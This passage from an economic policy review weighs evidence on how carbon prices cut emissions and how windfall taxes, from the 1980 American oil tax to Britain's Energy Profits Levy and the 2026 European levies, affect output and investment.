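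These estimates are too imprecise to rule out some loss of output. For value added in 2005–07, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 20% to a rise of about 12%. For the later years, the central estimate is a rise of almost 10%, and a fall of more than about 6% looks unlikely. A loss of more than about 7% of jobs looks unlikely in either period.

The savings seem to have come from new equipment. The firms spent more on cleaner production processes, such as efficient boilers, but did not shift towards gas or buy a larger share of their energy as electricity. In interviews from 2009, managers of firms in the system were also more likely than other managers to say they had improved their use of process heat.

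Colmer and colleagues use a model to explain how a tax could push a firm to invest in this way without making it produce less. In the model, a firm can pay a fixed cost once to lower its running costs afterwards. Suppose a factory emits 40,000 tonnes a year, and a new boiler would cost $1 million a year to finance, save $900,000 of fuel and cut emissions by 10,000 tonnes. Without a carbon price, the boiler would lose $100,000 a year, so the firm doesn't buy it. At $20 a tonne, the boiler also saves $200,000 in carbon costs, so the firm buys it. The firm then pays $600,000 for its remaining emissions but $900,000 less for fuel, so the factory costs less to run than it did before the tax. The boiler payments leave the firm worse off overall, but they are the same however much it produces, so it has no reason to produce less unless it closes altogether.

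The evidence on closures is weak. The study does not measure them directly because it includes only firms that appear in the data throughout, although firms in the system were no more likely than others to drop out of the sample. French manufacturers also received most of their permits free, so a tax on all their emissions might drive more firms out of business.

The headline estimate of the cut in emissions is also less certain than it looks. The firms in the system still emitted about 2.6 times as much as the firms they were matched with. When the researchers required much closer matches, the sample shrank by almost half and none of the effects was statistically significant, though the estimated cut for 2005–07 was broadly similar.

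Results from other countries are mixed. Colmer and colleagues cite studies that found lower emissions among Norwegian firms in the system but not among German or Lithuanian ones, and lower emissions per unit of output in Lithuania but not in Britain. Findings on output are more consistent. The studies generally found no harm to firms' economic performance, although a permit cost only €8 to €15 for most of 2008–12.

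### What each response depends on

Döbbeling-Hildebrandt (2024), in *Evidence synthesis methods to enhance climate policy evaluation for IPCC assessments*, a doctoral thesis, returns to the 80 evaluations in the meta-analysis to ask how carbon prices cut emissions and in what circumstances. This kind of review, a realist synthesis, collects researchers' explanations of why a policy works and tests each one against the evidence. The thesis groups 177 such explanations into nine mechanisms:

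| Mechanism | What it depends on | Evidence in the 80 evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to a cleaner fossil fuel | Suitable equipment, and a carbon price that outweighs the dirtier fuel's cost advantage | Strong for British power; limited elsewhere |
| Adopting low-carbon energy | Time to build or install it | Limited |
| Emitting less per unit of output | Affordable improvements, and time to make them | Fairly strong for China, Quebec and EU manufacturing |
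| Investing in equipment | Expected future prices, and access to finance | Scarce; mainly French manufacturers |
| Research and development | Time, and success in the research | Weak; China only |
| Producing or consuming less | Customers' willingness to go without or use something else | Found in some sectors, but not in total output |
| Moving production elsewhere | Spare capacity outside the scheme | Found in some schemes only |
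| Noticing the price | How visible the charge is | Some support |
| Expecting future prices | Whether people believe the announced price | Limited support |

The evidence is strongest for quick responses, partly because about 80% of the evaluations cover seven years or less. The average carbon price in these evaluations is about $19 a tonne. New power stations and inventions take longer, so the lack of evidence that carbon prices encourage them is not good evidence that carbon prices fail to do so.

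The thesis also helps explain why other electricity markets did not switch from coal to gas as Britain's did. It cites a calculation that a carbon price of €25 a tonne made enough gas plants cheaper to run than coal plants to meet usual demand. In Germany, the EU permit price was too low to do this until 2018. In the north-eastern United States, generators switched only while gas was cheap. In China, the authorities allotted generation to power stations without regard to cost, which left little room for a carbon price to change which plants ran. In Australia, large companies that owned both coal and gas plants may have had a reason to keep the coal plants running.

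Two studies of the EU system found that firms with spare permits cut emissions less than firms that were short of them, even though both faced the same price per tonne. In theory, both have equal reason to cut, because a firm can sell the permits it doesn't need. One possible explanation is that managers pay more attention to a bill than to a sale they could have made.

The evidence on invention comes entirely from China's pilot trading schemes. Two of three studies found that firms spent more on research, and others found more patents, including patents for green technology. Two studies attribute part of the fall in emissions to this innovation, but they cover only three and seven years. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt doubts that inventions could have cut emissions so soon, which seems right because a firm has to develop an invention and put it to use before it can reduce emissions. The review excludes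 studies that measure patents but not emissions, so it cannot settle whether carbon prices encourage invention.

Comparisons between taxed and untaxed firms could also miss the benefits of invention. If a taxed firm develops a cleaner furnace and its untaxed competitors buy it, emissions fall in both groups and the measured gap between them shrinks.

### Where the activity itself shrank

A carbon price did reduce activity in some sectors where making it cleaner was slow or difficult and customers had another way to travel. The EU system led to fewer flights of under 1,000 kilometres. Airlines can't switch fuels the way a power company can, and many passengers on short routes could take a train instead. British Columbia's carbon tax reduced petrol use in larger cities but not in more rural areas, perhaps because city residents can more easily take a bus, cycle or walk.

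Several studies found that China's pilot schemes also reduced power generation. In the north-eastern United States, power stations burned less coal without burning more gas, and the states imported more electricity. Emissions per unit of electricity generated in the region appear to have risen, whereas they fell in Britain. Similar policies in the same industry can therefore work mainly through cleaner production in one place and through lower local output in another.

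These reductions rarely show up in the wider economy. Studies of the Chinese pilots, British Columbia and European carbon taxes generally find no fall in total output, although one study of Quebec's trading system found fewer jobs and inferred that firms were producing less. A decline in one sector may be too small to show in the total, or other sectors may grow as customers spend elsewhere.

What a tax is charged on also affects how firms respond. If Britain had charged the same amount on every megawatt-hour, whatever the fuel, coal would have kept its cost advantage over gas, and the tax could have cut emissions only by reducing electricity use. That would have been a worse climate policy but a more direct way to slow electricity generation. Even when a tax falls on an activity's main input, firms can avoid some of it by using that input more efficiently. A data centre taxed on its electricity,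 for example, can install more efficient chips and do just as much computing.

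## When does a tax on windfall profits reduce output?

A windfall tax does not reduce output if it takes only economic rent. The American windfall tax on oil, which lasted from 1980 to 1988, took more than rent because it was charged on each barrel produced. It probably cut domestic oil production by a few per cent during the years when it raised money.

### Why a tax on pure profit changes nothing

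The baker in the earlier example kept baking 120 loaves under a profit tax, and two lines of algebra show why the tax rate doesn't matter. A firm that earns a profit of π(q) from a quantity q keeps (1 − τ)π(q) under a tax at rate τ. At the best choice, producing slightly more adds nothing to what it keeps:

(1 − τ)π′(q) = 0

π′(q) = 0

Here π′(q) is the profit on the last unit. Dividing the first line by 1 − τ gives the second, which is also the condition for the most profitable output without a tax. The second line doesn't contain the tax rate, so the firm produces as much under a 90% tax as under a 10% tax.

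This requires π to be net of every cost, but ordinary company taxes don't allow for all of them. *Excess Profit Taxes* (Hebous, Prihardini and Vernon, 2022) shows this with similar algebra. A firm can usually deduct the wear on its machines and the interest on its loans, but not the return that its shareholders require. Suppose shareholders require 8% a year and a machine loses 10% of its value a year. Without a tax, the firm buys the machine if it earns at least 18% of its cost each year. Under a 40% company tax, the machine must earn 10% + 8%/(1 − 0.4), or about 23%, so the firm no longer buys one that would earn 20%. If the firm could also deduct the 8%, the threshold would go back to 18%.

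Many of the excess profits taxes of the First World War included a deduction of this kind. Canada's tax of 1916 took 25% of profits above 7% of a firm's capital. The right percentage is hard to choose. If it is lower than investors require, the tax still discourages some worthwhile investment, but if it is too high, firms gain by spending on things they don't need, which the oil industry calls "gold-plating".

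### The cash-flow tax

Pure profit is also hard to measure year by year. A tax office would have to work out how much value a company's equipment had lost and, for an oil company, how much it gave up by selling its oil now instead of later. A cash-flow tax avoids both problems. Each year, the company pays tax on everything it receives minus everything it spends that year, including on investment. If it spends more than it receives, the government pays it the tax rate times the difference. Sinn (1989) credits the economist Cary Brown with the first analysis of such a tax, in 1948.

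Suppose an oil platform costs $100 million to build and will bring in revenue worth $110 million in today's money, with no running costs. A 40% cash-flow tax in effect makes the government a partner with a 40% share of both the costs and the revenue. It refunds $40 million of the cost and later takes $44 million of the revenue. The company puts in $60 million and gets back $66 million, so it gains $6 million instead of $10 million, but that is still 10% on the money it put in. If the revenue were worth only $95 million, the company would lose $5 million without the tax and $3 million with it, so it wouldn't build the platform in either case.

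*Rent Taxes and Royalties in Designing Fiscal Regimes for Non-Renewable Resources* (Boadway and Keen, 2014) proves that the tax does not affect the company's later decisions either. In the model, a company decides how much to invest, how fast to extract the oil and when to close the field, without knowing future prices. The tax multiplies the value of every option by 1 − τ, so the best option stays the best, and the company closes the field on the same date as it would without the tax.

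This result depends on immediate deduction. If the company had to deduct the $100 million in ten equal yearly parts, the deductions would be worth only about $67 million today at an interest rate of 8%. The tax relief would fall from $40 million to $27 million, and a platform that would have gained $6 million after tax would lose $7 million. The government can fix this by adding interest to unused deductions. A tax on revenue is worse because it allows no deductions. Even at a rate of 10%, it would leave the company with $99 million, less than the platform cost.

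A windfall tax that doesn't refund losses especially discourages risky projects. Suppose a small company can drill a well for $10 million, with a one in four chance of finding oil worth $48 million. On average, the well gains $2 million. A 50% tax that refunds losses reduces the average gain to $1 million, so drilling still makes sense. Without refunds, the company pays $19 million in tax if it finds oil and gets nothing back if it doesn't. The average tax is $4.75 million, so the well loses $2.75 million on average. A large company suffers less because it can deduct its dry wells from the profits on its successful ones. In 2014, according to Boadway and Keen, Norway was perhaps the only country that refunded exploration losses in full.

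The tax rate also has to stay the same. If a company deducts the cost of a platform at 25% and later pays tax on the revenue at 40%, it recovers 25% of the cost but gives up 40% of the revenue. This condition is hard for windfall taxes to meet because governments tend to impose them after prices have jumped, as several in Europe did in 2022. Firms may then fear another levy after the next jump.

### The American oil tax of 1980

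The United States controlled the price of domestic oil from 1971. By 1979, oil from old fields sold for about $6 a barrel while the world price averaged about $24, and President Carter decided to phase out the controls. The windfall profit tax came out of a compromise with Congress over that decision, according to *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s*, a 2006 Congressional Research Service report. Congressional staff expected the end of controls to raise the industry's profits by more than $400 billion over the next decade. Companies had drilled many of the wells expecting the controlled price, so lawmakers thought most of these profits would lead to little extra oil production.

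Carter signed the *Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax Act of 1980* that April. It taxed the difference between a barrel's selling price and a base price, which rose with inflation. The rates and base prices depended on which of three tiers the oil belonged to:

| Tier | Main kinds of oil | Rate for large companies | Rate for independent producers | Average base price, 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oil from fields already producing before 1979 | 70% | 50% | $12.81 |
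| 2 | Oil from "stripper" wells, which yield 10 barrels a day or less | 60% | 30% | $15.20 |
| 3 | Newly discovered oil, heavy oil and some oil that is hard to recover | 30% | 30% | $16.55 |

Independent producers paid the lower rates on up to 1,000 barrels a day. Congress soon exempted their stripper wells and reduced the rate on newly discovered oil to 22.5%. The Act also exempted oil owned by state governments, some charities and Native American tribes, along with new oil from much of Alaska. In 1985, about a third of domestic oil was exempt.

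Congress was trying to tax economic rent, and it set the highest rates on oil that it expected companies to produce anyway. But the tax on a barrel depended on the kind of well and the selling price, not on the cost of production. At a selling price of $30 and a base price of $15, a large company owed $10.50 on a barrel of old oil whether the barrel had cost $5 or $25 to produce. This made the tax an excise, the term used in the Act.

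### One barrel, taxed two ways

A barrel that costs $25 to produce and sells for $30 earns a profit of $5 before tax. If the company had to pay $10.50 in tax on the price above the base, it would lose $5.50, so it does better to leave the oil in the ground. A 70% tax on profit would take only $3.50, and the company would produce the barrel and keep $1.50. The tax on the price above the base works like a fall in the selling price from $30 to $19.50, which makes every barrel that costs between those two amounts unprofitable.

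Congress had anticipated this problem, and the Act capped the taxable windfall on a barrel at 90% of the net income from it. (The Congressional Research Service describes this as a limit on the tax itself, but the Act applies it to the amount taxed.) Net income on the $25 barrel is $5, so the company would pay 70% of $4.50, or $3.15, and would produce the barrel after all. *Windfall Profit Tax*, a primer on this limit, explains that it was meant to prevent companies from abandoning high-cost properties early because of the tax.

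The protection was incomplete, because the Act averaged net income over all the taxable barrels a property produced in a year. Suppose a property yields 1,000 barrels at a cost of $10 each, and the company could pump another 100 at $25 each. With the extra barrels, net income would average about $18.60 a barrel. The limit would be 90% of that, or about $16.80, which is more than the $15 windfall, so it would have no effect. The company would owe the full $10.50 on each extra barrel and lose $5.50, so it wouldn't pump them. It would pump them under a tax on the property's total profit.

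On properties where the limit did apply, a large company selling old oil paid 63% of its net income from the property in tax (70% of 90%), so the tax worked much like a profit tax. But in calculating the limit, the company deducted drilling costs gradually as the property produced oil, whereas a cash-flow tax would have let it deduct them when it paid them.

The limit seems to have reduced the total tax only modestly. Adjustments cut the tax due by about 9% in 1984 and about 10% in 1985, according to the IRS, the American tax office. *Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax, 1984* attributes most of these adjustments to the limit and the rest to corrections of earlier errors. Producers claimed further refunds on their income tax returns, so the full reduction was somewhat larger.

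### How California's wells responded

Oil producers' response to price changes is usually hard to measure. Wells that produce the same kind of oil get the same price, so there is no comparison group when the price changes. Producers' expectations about future prices also often change at the same time. The windfall tax provided a comparison by taxing similar wells at different rates.

Rao (2018), in *Taxes and US Oil Production*, used this to study onshore oil wells in California. The state required operators to report each well's output every month, and the main analysis covers about 75,000 wells from 1977 to 1985. Rao calculated each well's after-tax price each month from the quality of its oil, its past output, whether it had produced in 1978 and the rules in force at the time. These prices differed partly because of the tax and partly because the government lifted price controls on some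 kinds of oil earlier than on others.

Rao measured how far each well's output and after-tax price were from the well's own average, then subtracted the average of these differences across all wells in the same month. The first step removes lasting differences between wells, such as higher running costs, and the second removes influences common to all wells, such as news about future oil prices. Rao could then test whether a well produced more when its after-tax price was unusually high compared with other wells' prices. This method extends difference-in-differences to thousands of wells and many price changes, and it relies on a similar parallel-trends assumption.

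In the published study, a 1% rise in the after-tax price increased a well's output by between 0.30 and 0.37%. An extra dollar a barrel after tax raised the average well's output by about 9 barrels a month, from a base of 476. Pumped wells accounted for the response. Rao found no significant change in output from wells that flow under natural pressure, which are expensive to speed up or slow down.

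The $10.50 tax in the example above cuts the price a producer receives by 35%. If these elasticities hold for a change this large, the tax would reduce output by roughly 10 to 13%. Most oil carried a smaller tax. The elasticity may also be somewhat lower than the published range. Rao's estimate fell to 0.15 when comparing only wells with oil of similar heaviness, and it was 0.22 for wells that could already produce before 1980.

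Few operators responded by shutting their wells. A 10% fall in the after-tax price raised the share of shut wells by about one percentage point among wells that opened or closed during the study, and by about half a point among all wells. Shutting a well often means losing the remaining oil for good, because operators rarely reopen it, whereas a well that pumps more slowly can produce that oil later.

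Companies could also have avoided some of the tax by pumping more from lightly taxed wells and less from heavily taxed ones nearby. They might even have shifted output only in their records, because they usually metered a whole lease (the plot a company rents for drilling) and estimated each well's share. If such shifting were common, the output of whole leases would have responded much less than that of single wells. The elasticity was 0.25 for leases and 0.30 for wells, a difference that could be due to chance. The lease figure was lower in every comparison Rao made, so a little shifting may have occurred, but it does not explain most of the response.

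Californian oil is heavy and costly to extract, so the state's producers may be more sensitive to a tax than producers elsewhere. They also knew the tax was temporary, so they had a reason to leave oil in the ground until it expired. Rao therefore treats the estimates as an upper bound on how existing wells would respond to a permanent tax. But the study doesn't measure exploration, so it leaves out any output lost because the tax deterred companies from drilling new wells.

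### How many barrels did the tax cost?

The Congressional Research Service estimated that the tax reduced American oil production by between 320 million and 1,269 million barrels from 1980 to 1986. It did not measure this from output. For each year, it calculated how far the tax lowered the price that producers received, assuming no effect on the world price, and multiplied the result by an elasticity. Published elasticities varied so widely that it tried three:

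| Assumed elasticity | Barrels lost | Share of domestic production | Share of imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 320 million | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 795 million | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| 0.8 | 1,269 million | 4.8% | 12.7% |

The agency's report gives the largest loss, 1,269 million barrels, as 8.0% of domestic production in its summary but 4.8% in its main text. The 4.8% is right, because if 320 million barrels were 1.2% of production, total production was about 26.7 billion barrels, and 1,269 million is about 4.8% of that. The 8.0% may be a copying error, since the same number appears in the agency's table as a share of imports. *Windfall Profit Tax on Crude Oil* (Lazzari 1990), an earlier report for the agency, put the loss at 3 to 6% of production, but it used elasticities of 0.5 and 1.0.

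With Rao's elasticities of 0.30 to 0.37, the agency's method gives a narrower range of losses, about 470 to 590 million barrels, or roughly 2% of production.

That is probably too low, because the agency seems to have understated the fall in price. Its results imply that the tax lowered the average price by about 6%, but the tax raised about $80 billion on roughly 26.5 billion barrels. That is $3 a barrel, or 11% of an assumed average price of $27. The difference appears to come from the agency's formula, which subtracts the income tax that companies saved by deducting the windfall tax. Income tax reduces the after-tax revenue from a barrel and the after-tax cost of producing it by the same percentage, so it shouldn't affect which barrels are worth pumping. Without that subtraction, Rao's elasticities imply a loss of 3 to 4%, or around a billion barrels.

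These estimates compare the tax with a free market, but it can also be compared with price controls. At the average 1980 world price of about $32, a large company kept roughly $19 from a barrel of old oil after the 70% tax. Under the 1979 controls, it had received $6 or $13, depending on the field. *The crude oil windfall profit tax act of 1980* (1987) therefore concludes that, compared with keeping the controls, the Act increased production from old fields and reduced production of oil that had already been mostly free of controls. This comparison is less relevant after September 1981, when the controls were due to expire anyway.

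### Imports, paperwork and repeal

American refiners could buy untaxed foreign oil at the world price, so domestic producers could not pass the tax on, and imports replaced the barrels they didn't pump. This became one of the main arguments for repeal. Imports rose from 32% of the oil that Americans used in 1985 to nearly 38% in 1986, but falling oil prices are a better explanation for that rise than the tax. The world price fell from about $30 in the autumn of 1985 to little more than $10 the next summer, which discouraged domestic drilling and encouraged consumption. That was below the tax's base prices, so producers owed almost nothing, and the tax can't explain much of the rise in imports.

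Tying the tax to the oil price also limited the harm to production, because the tax shrank as prices fell. A fixed charge per barrel would have taken the largest share of the price when producers could least afford it.

But the same link made the revenue unreliable. The government had expected to collect $393 billion by 1990 because it assumed oil prices would keep rising, but it collected about $80 billion. After subtracting the income tax that companies no longer paid and the tax on the government's own oil, the gain was only about $38 billion.

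The tax was also complicated to collect. About a million people and organisations had a share in oil production, sometimes hundreds in a single property. For each sale, someone had to work out the oil's tier, its base price, the state taxes on it and whether the net-income limit applied. Congress's auditors called it "perhaps the largest and most complex tax ever levied on a U.S. industry." Oil companies said complying cost them $40 to $50 million a year, and press reports put the cost of collection at up to $15 million, according to Tax Notes' *The Windfall Profit Tax* (2005). Those costs were small compared with the $22 billion the tax raised in 1982, but in 1987 it raised only $15 million and companies still had to do the paperwork. Congress repealed it in August 1988.

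When oil prices rose again in 2005, members of Congress introduced 14 bills for a new windfall tax. The Congressional Research Service suggested an extra income tax on the profits from producing oil instead of another charge on each barrel. In the short run, companies would have the same reasons to pump their existing wells. But the tax would reduce the return on new investment, so over time it would probably reduce drilling and output too, just as a company tax discourages a firm from buying a machine that earns 20%.

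## What have windfall taxes since 2022 done to investment?

Windfall taxes have raised tens of billions of euros in Europe since 2022, but it is hard to tell how much they have reduced investment. Britain's tax on oil and gas producers has run the longest. In theory, it made new investment cheaper for companies that already had large profits, but the industry blames it for driving investment out of the North Sea.

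### Europe's emergency taxes

In October 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices, EU governments agreed on a temporary tax, called a solidarity contribution, on the surplus profits of oil, gas, coal and refining companies. It covered 2022 and 2023 and applied to profits more than 20% above a company's average over the previous four years, according to *Advocate General Rantos* (2026), a Court of Justice of the European Union press release on a legal challenge to the tax. The rate was at least 33%. The tax raised nearly €29 billion, according to a European Commission document cited in Offshore Engineer's *EU Weighs New Tax on Oil and Gas Windfall Profits* (2026).

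Suppose a company's profits averaged €100 million over the four earlier years and jumped to €200 million in 2022. The first €120 million is exempt, so the company owes 33% of the remaining €80 million, or €26.4 million. By October 2022, the company had already earned most of that year's profit, and the tax couldn't change how it had done so. It had more reason to respond in 2023, because the tax took a third of every euro of profit above the exempt amount.

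The baseline was a rough guide to economic rent. It included the pandemic, when many refiners lost money. A refiner might have made €100 million in each of the first two years, lost €60 million in the third and made €60 million in the fourth. Its average would be €50 million and its exemption €60 million. If its profits then returned to €100 million, it would owe tax on €40 million of "surplus" without having had a windfall. The exemption also did not adjust for growth. A company that opened a new plant and raised its profits from €100 million to €150 million would owe tax on €30 million even if prices had stayed the same. Canada's excess profits tax of 1916 avoided this problem because a firm's exemption rose with its capital.

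These flaws probably did little direct harm to investment, because few companies can plan, build and profit from a new plant within two years. They would matter more if investors came to expect such a tax after every jump in prices.

The other measure capped the revenue of wind, solar, nuclear and some other power stations at €180 a megawatt-hour from December 2022 to June 2023. Gas plants often set the price of electricity for the whole market, so these stations were earning gas-driven prices without buying gas. If the market price was €300, a wind farm kept €180 and the government could collect up to €120. Like the American oil tax of 1980, the cap applied to revenue rather than profit, but it was far above the cost of running a wind farm or nuclear plant for another hour, so owners had no reason to generate less. It could still discourage future projects, whose owners could now expect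 to lose some of their income in the best years. In 2023 the Commission advised against extending the cap, partly because countries had applied it so differently that investors were unsure of the rules.

### Britain's Energy Profits Levy

Britain's Energy Profits Levy began in May 2022 as a temporary tax on the profits of companies that produce oil and gas in Britain and its waters, mostly in the North Sea. It is charged on top of two permanent taxes on those profits, at 30% and 10%. The levy was due to expire at the end of 2025, but governments have raised its rate twice and postponed its end three times, most recently to March 2030, according to *Oil and gas revenues*, a guide from the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official budget forecaster.

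The rate alone is a poor guide to the effect on investment, because companies can deduct what they invest. At first, they could subtract £1.80 from the profits subject to the levy for every £1 they invested, which saved them 45p at the 25% rate. The same £1 also saved about 46p in the permanent taxes, 40p of it from an immediate deduction and the rest from a separate allowance. The investment therefore cost the company about 9p after tax.

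In January 2023 the government raised the levy to 35% and cut the deduction to £1.29, which left the saving at 45p. In November 2024 a new government raised the rate to 38% and cut the deduction for ordinary investment to £1, with a larger one for equipment that reduces emissions. The saving fell to 38p. The last column of this table shows how much income £1 of investment must bring in to break even, in today's money and with tax rates staying the same:

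| Starting date | Levy rate | Total tax on profit | After-tax cost of investing £1 | Income needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the levy | none | 40% | 54p | 90p |
| May 2022 | 25% | 65% | 9p | 25p |
| January 2023 | 35% | 75% | 9p | 34p |
| November 2024 | 38% | 78% | 16p | 72p |

Under the first version of the levy, a company paid 9p of each £1 it spent and taxpayers covered the other 91p. The company kept 35% of the income, so it could profit from spending £1 to earn 26p. This is an extreme case of the gold-plating that overly generous deductions encourage. Even under the current rules, a company needs to earn only 72p for each £1 it spends to break even, compared with 90p before the levy. It needs to earn even less if the income arrives after the levy has ended, because it then keeps 60% of the income instead of 22%.

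Some companies responded as these figures suggest, or at least were not put off. Shell committed to Jackdaw, a North Sea gas field, two months after the levy began, and said in October 2022 that it had not yet paid any of the levy because it was investing so much. In September 2023, with the levy at 35%, Equinor and Ithaca Energy committed $3.8 billion to the Rosebank oil field. A government that wants to tax existing profits without discouraging new fields has to offer some relief like this allowance, which campaigners called a loophole, but Britain made the mistake in 2022 of offering more than the levy would later take back.

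### Why companies might still invest less

The calculation above assumes that a company has enough taxable profit to use the deductions at once, which a newcomer without producing fields does not. If the levy were permanent and the newcomer had to wait five years for its levy relief, with no interest added, the 38p would be worth only 26p today at an interest rate of 8%. The newcomer would then need to earn about £1.27 for each £1 invested, instead of 72p. So the same tax can encourage investment by a large producer and discourage it by a small developer with a better project.

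The levy also takes cash that companies might have invested. In theory, this wouldn't reduce investment if companies could borrow for any project worth more than it costs. But banks lend to smaller oil companies largely on the value of their reserves after tax, and a higher tax on existing fields lowers that value.

At the end of a field's life, companies also can't deduct the cost of dismantling platforms and sealing wells from the profits subject to the levy, according to Deloitte's *Upstream oil and gas taxation*. A cash-flow tax would allow that deduction, which at a 38% rate would save a company £3.8 million on £10 million of dismantling.

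Harbour Energy, then the largest producer in British waters, became the industry's best-known example. It made about $2.5 billion before tax in 2022 and $8 million after tax, and it cut jobs in Aberdeen and blamed the levy. The levy was less harsh that year than the $8 million suggests, because the accounts included a one-off charge of about $1.5 billion, mostly for tax due later. But Harbour was also complaining about the future. A company that planned a project in May 2022 expected the levy to end by 2026, but two and a half years later the end date was 2030.

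Critics of the industry reply that Norway also takes 78% of oil companies' profits, and companies keep investing there. That is good evidence against the claim that no company will invest at such a rate. It is a weaker defence of the British levy, because Norway refunds losses, has changed its overall rate much less often and has more oil and gas left.

### The levy, geology and the courts

North Sea output has fallen since the levy began, but it was falling long before. Harriet Cross, a Conservative MP whose constituency is in north-east Scotland, told Parliament in December 2025 that expected oil and gas revenue had dropped by £6.2 billion, or 40%, in a year, and that production was forecast to fall by 55% for gas and 33% for oil. Cross blamed taxes and regulation, saying, "None of that is to do with the size of the basin" (Parallel Parliament, *Office for Budget Responsibility Forecasts*,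 2025).

Falling revenue is weak evidence for that claim. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) says that mergers were a key reason for its lower forecast in November 2025. Some North Sea companies have large losses from earlier years but too little profit to set them against. When such a company merges with a profitable one, the combined company can use the losses to reduce its tax bill, and the government collects less from the same amount of oil. The OBR estimates that recent mergers and others it expects will cost the government £2.1 billion between 2026–27 and 2031–32. (This affects the permanent taxes, because companies can't use those old losses against the levy.)

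Output forecasts give a better sense of what the levy could have done. Production has been declining since the early 2000s, about two decades before the levy began. The OBR expects it to fall by around 10% a year from 2027 to 2031, or by around 14% a year if no new fields open. Over five years, those rates would reduce output by 41% and 53% respectively.

If the levy stopped all of those new fields, output after five years would be about a fifth lower than otherwise, and the 41% drop would come about a year and a half sooner. That is roughly the largest effect the levy could have through new fields. It could also reduce output from existing fields if companies drilled fewer extra wells there. But most of the forecast decline would happen even if nothing further held back new fields, which contradicts Cross's claim that geology has nothing to do with it.

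Licensing and court rulings have also held back new fields. The Labour government elected in 2024 banned new drilling licences, though companies can still ask to develop discoveries in areas they already hold licences for. In January 2025 a Scottish court ruled that earlier ministers had approved Jackdaw and Rosebank unlawfully, because they had ignored the emissions from burning the fuel. The government approved Jackdaw again in October 2026. Lyon (2026), in *Healey's Budget prices in wave of fresh North Sea drilling*, reports that ministers had still not decided on Rosebank, although the budget forecast assumes that it will go ahead, along with other discoveries totalling more than a billion barrels. The companies had committed to both fields after the levy began, so the tax is not to blame for these delays.

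Gas prices also fell sharply after their 2022 peak, which made new gas fields less attractive whatever the tax. They have since risen again. Carbon Brief's *UK budget 2026* (2026) quotes the OBR's figure that fossil fuel prices rose by 83% in the year to September 2026. A comparison of investment before and after May 2022 would combine the effects of all these changes.

The British levy taxes every producer at the same rate, so there is no obvious comparison group like the differently taxed wells that Rao studied. Norway is an imperfect comparison because its fields differ from Britain's in age and size, and it changed its own oil taxes over the same period. Changes in investment also take years to affect output, and the OBR points out that production today depends partly on what companies spent before the levy.

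The levy has probably discouraged some projects, especially among small developers and since the 2024 changes. The evidence doesn't support a precise figure or the claim that the levy caused most of the North Sea's decline.

### Revenue and what replaces the levy

The levy is still in force at 38%. In December 2025 James Murray, then a Treasury minister, told MPs that it would end in 2030, or sooner if prices fell far enough (Parallel Parliament). For it to end early, average oil and gas prices must both stay below set thresholds for six months. The OBR now expects that in September 2029, two years later than it forecast in March 2026.

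Higher prices have also raised the forecast for revenue. In March the OBR expected the levy to raise £2.5 billion between 2026–27 and 2030–31. By October it expected £9 billion. All oil and gas taxes together are forecast to raise £5.1 billion in 2026–27, a quarter more than the year before, and close to nothing by 2031–32, once the levy has ended and output has shrunk further. Like the American tax before it, the levy has been an unreliable source of revenue, though this time the change in the forecast favoured the government.

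The government plans to replace the levy with a permanent charge called the Oil and Gas Price Mechanism, which will take 35% of revenue above a threshold. For 2026–27, Deloitte gives thresholds of $90 a barrel for oil and 90p a therm for gas, rising each year with inflation. A company that sold a barrel for $100 would owe $3.50 whatever the barrel had cost to produce. This has the same flaw as the American tax, because a barrel that cost $98 would become unprofitable. But few companies plan around barrels that expensive, and they will owe nothing when prices are below the threshold. Companies will also know the rules before they invest, which they did not in 2022.

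### Bank levies

Several governments also imposed windfall taxes on banks, whose profits rose with interest rates. Making a new loan is a bank's closest equivalent to investing in a new oil field.

Spain's levy for 2023 and 2024 took 4.8% of large banks' net income from interest and fees. If a bank borrows at 2% and lends at 4%, the levy takes about a tenth of a percentage point from its two-point margin. That is small compared with the interest rate rises of those years, so any effect on lending would be hard to detect.

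Italy's cabinet approved a 40% tax on part of the banks' higher interest income on 7 August 2023. The next day, shares in Intesa Sanpaolo fell by almost 9% and those in UniCredit by about 6%. That evening the finance ministry announced a limit on what each bank would pay, and the shares recovered some of the loss. The final law let banks put two and a half times the tax into their reserves instead of paying it. The big banks did so, and the tax raised almost nothing.

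The fall in share prices shows that investors expected the tax to cost the banks money, or feared that other taxes would follow, but it doesn't show that the banks lent less. The final version of the tax may even have supported lending, since a bank with larger reserves can absorb more bad loans.

Britain will take a similar step by doubling its surcharge on bank profits from 3% to 6% from January 2027 until March 2028. The OBR expects it to raise £2.4 billion in 2027–28.

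### The 2026 round

Energy prices jumped again in 2026 when war between Iran, the United States and Israel disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Oil reached nearly $120 a barrel in late April. Portugal imposed a 33% tax on the extraordinary profits of oil and refining companies that year. By August it had joined Germany, Spain, Italy, Poland and Austria in asking for an EU-wide tax (Euronews, *Six EU countries push for windfall tax on oil companies*, 2026). Finance ministers considered the idea in September (The Irish Times, *EU ministers mull windfall tax on excessive profits of power companies*, 2026). In October Wopke Hoekstra, the EU's climate and taxation commissioner, said the Commission was setting up a working group to study whether such a tax was viable (Offshore Engineer). The Commission has not committed to proposing one.

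Poland went ahead alone, after a dispute between its government and its president, Karol Nawrocki. Nawrocki sent the first bill to the Constitutional Tribunal instead of signing it. Parliament passed a second version in September by 237 votes to 202 and extended the tax to the first quarter of 2027, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm ponownie przyjął windfall tax* (2026). Nawrocki objected that the bill was retroactive and did not guarantee that the money would go towards lower fuel prices (pb.pl's *Prezydent ocenia, że ustawa dot. windfall tax jest niekonstytucyjna* (2026)). But with fuel prices soaring, he signed it on 1 October. Parkiet's *Prezydent podpisał ustawę paliwową* (2026) reports that he is still asking the Tribunal to review the law.

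The Polish tax takes 60% of excess profits from selling liquid fuels. Tilles (2026), in *Polish president backs down and approves government's windfall tax on fuel companies*, explains that the exempt amount is what a company would have earned at its average 2025 margin plus 20%. Suppose a company made 50 groszy a litre in 2025 and makes 80 now. The first 60 are exempt, the tax takes 12 of the other 20, and the company keeps 68. If the exemption applies to each litre, it grows with sales, unlike the fixed baseline the EU used in 2022, and a company that sells more fuel at an ordinary margin owes nothing extra. The government expects the tax to raise about 4 billion zloty (€914 million), less than the 4.7 billion it spent earlier in the year to hold down fuel prices.

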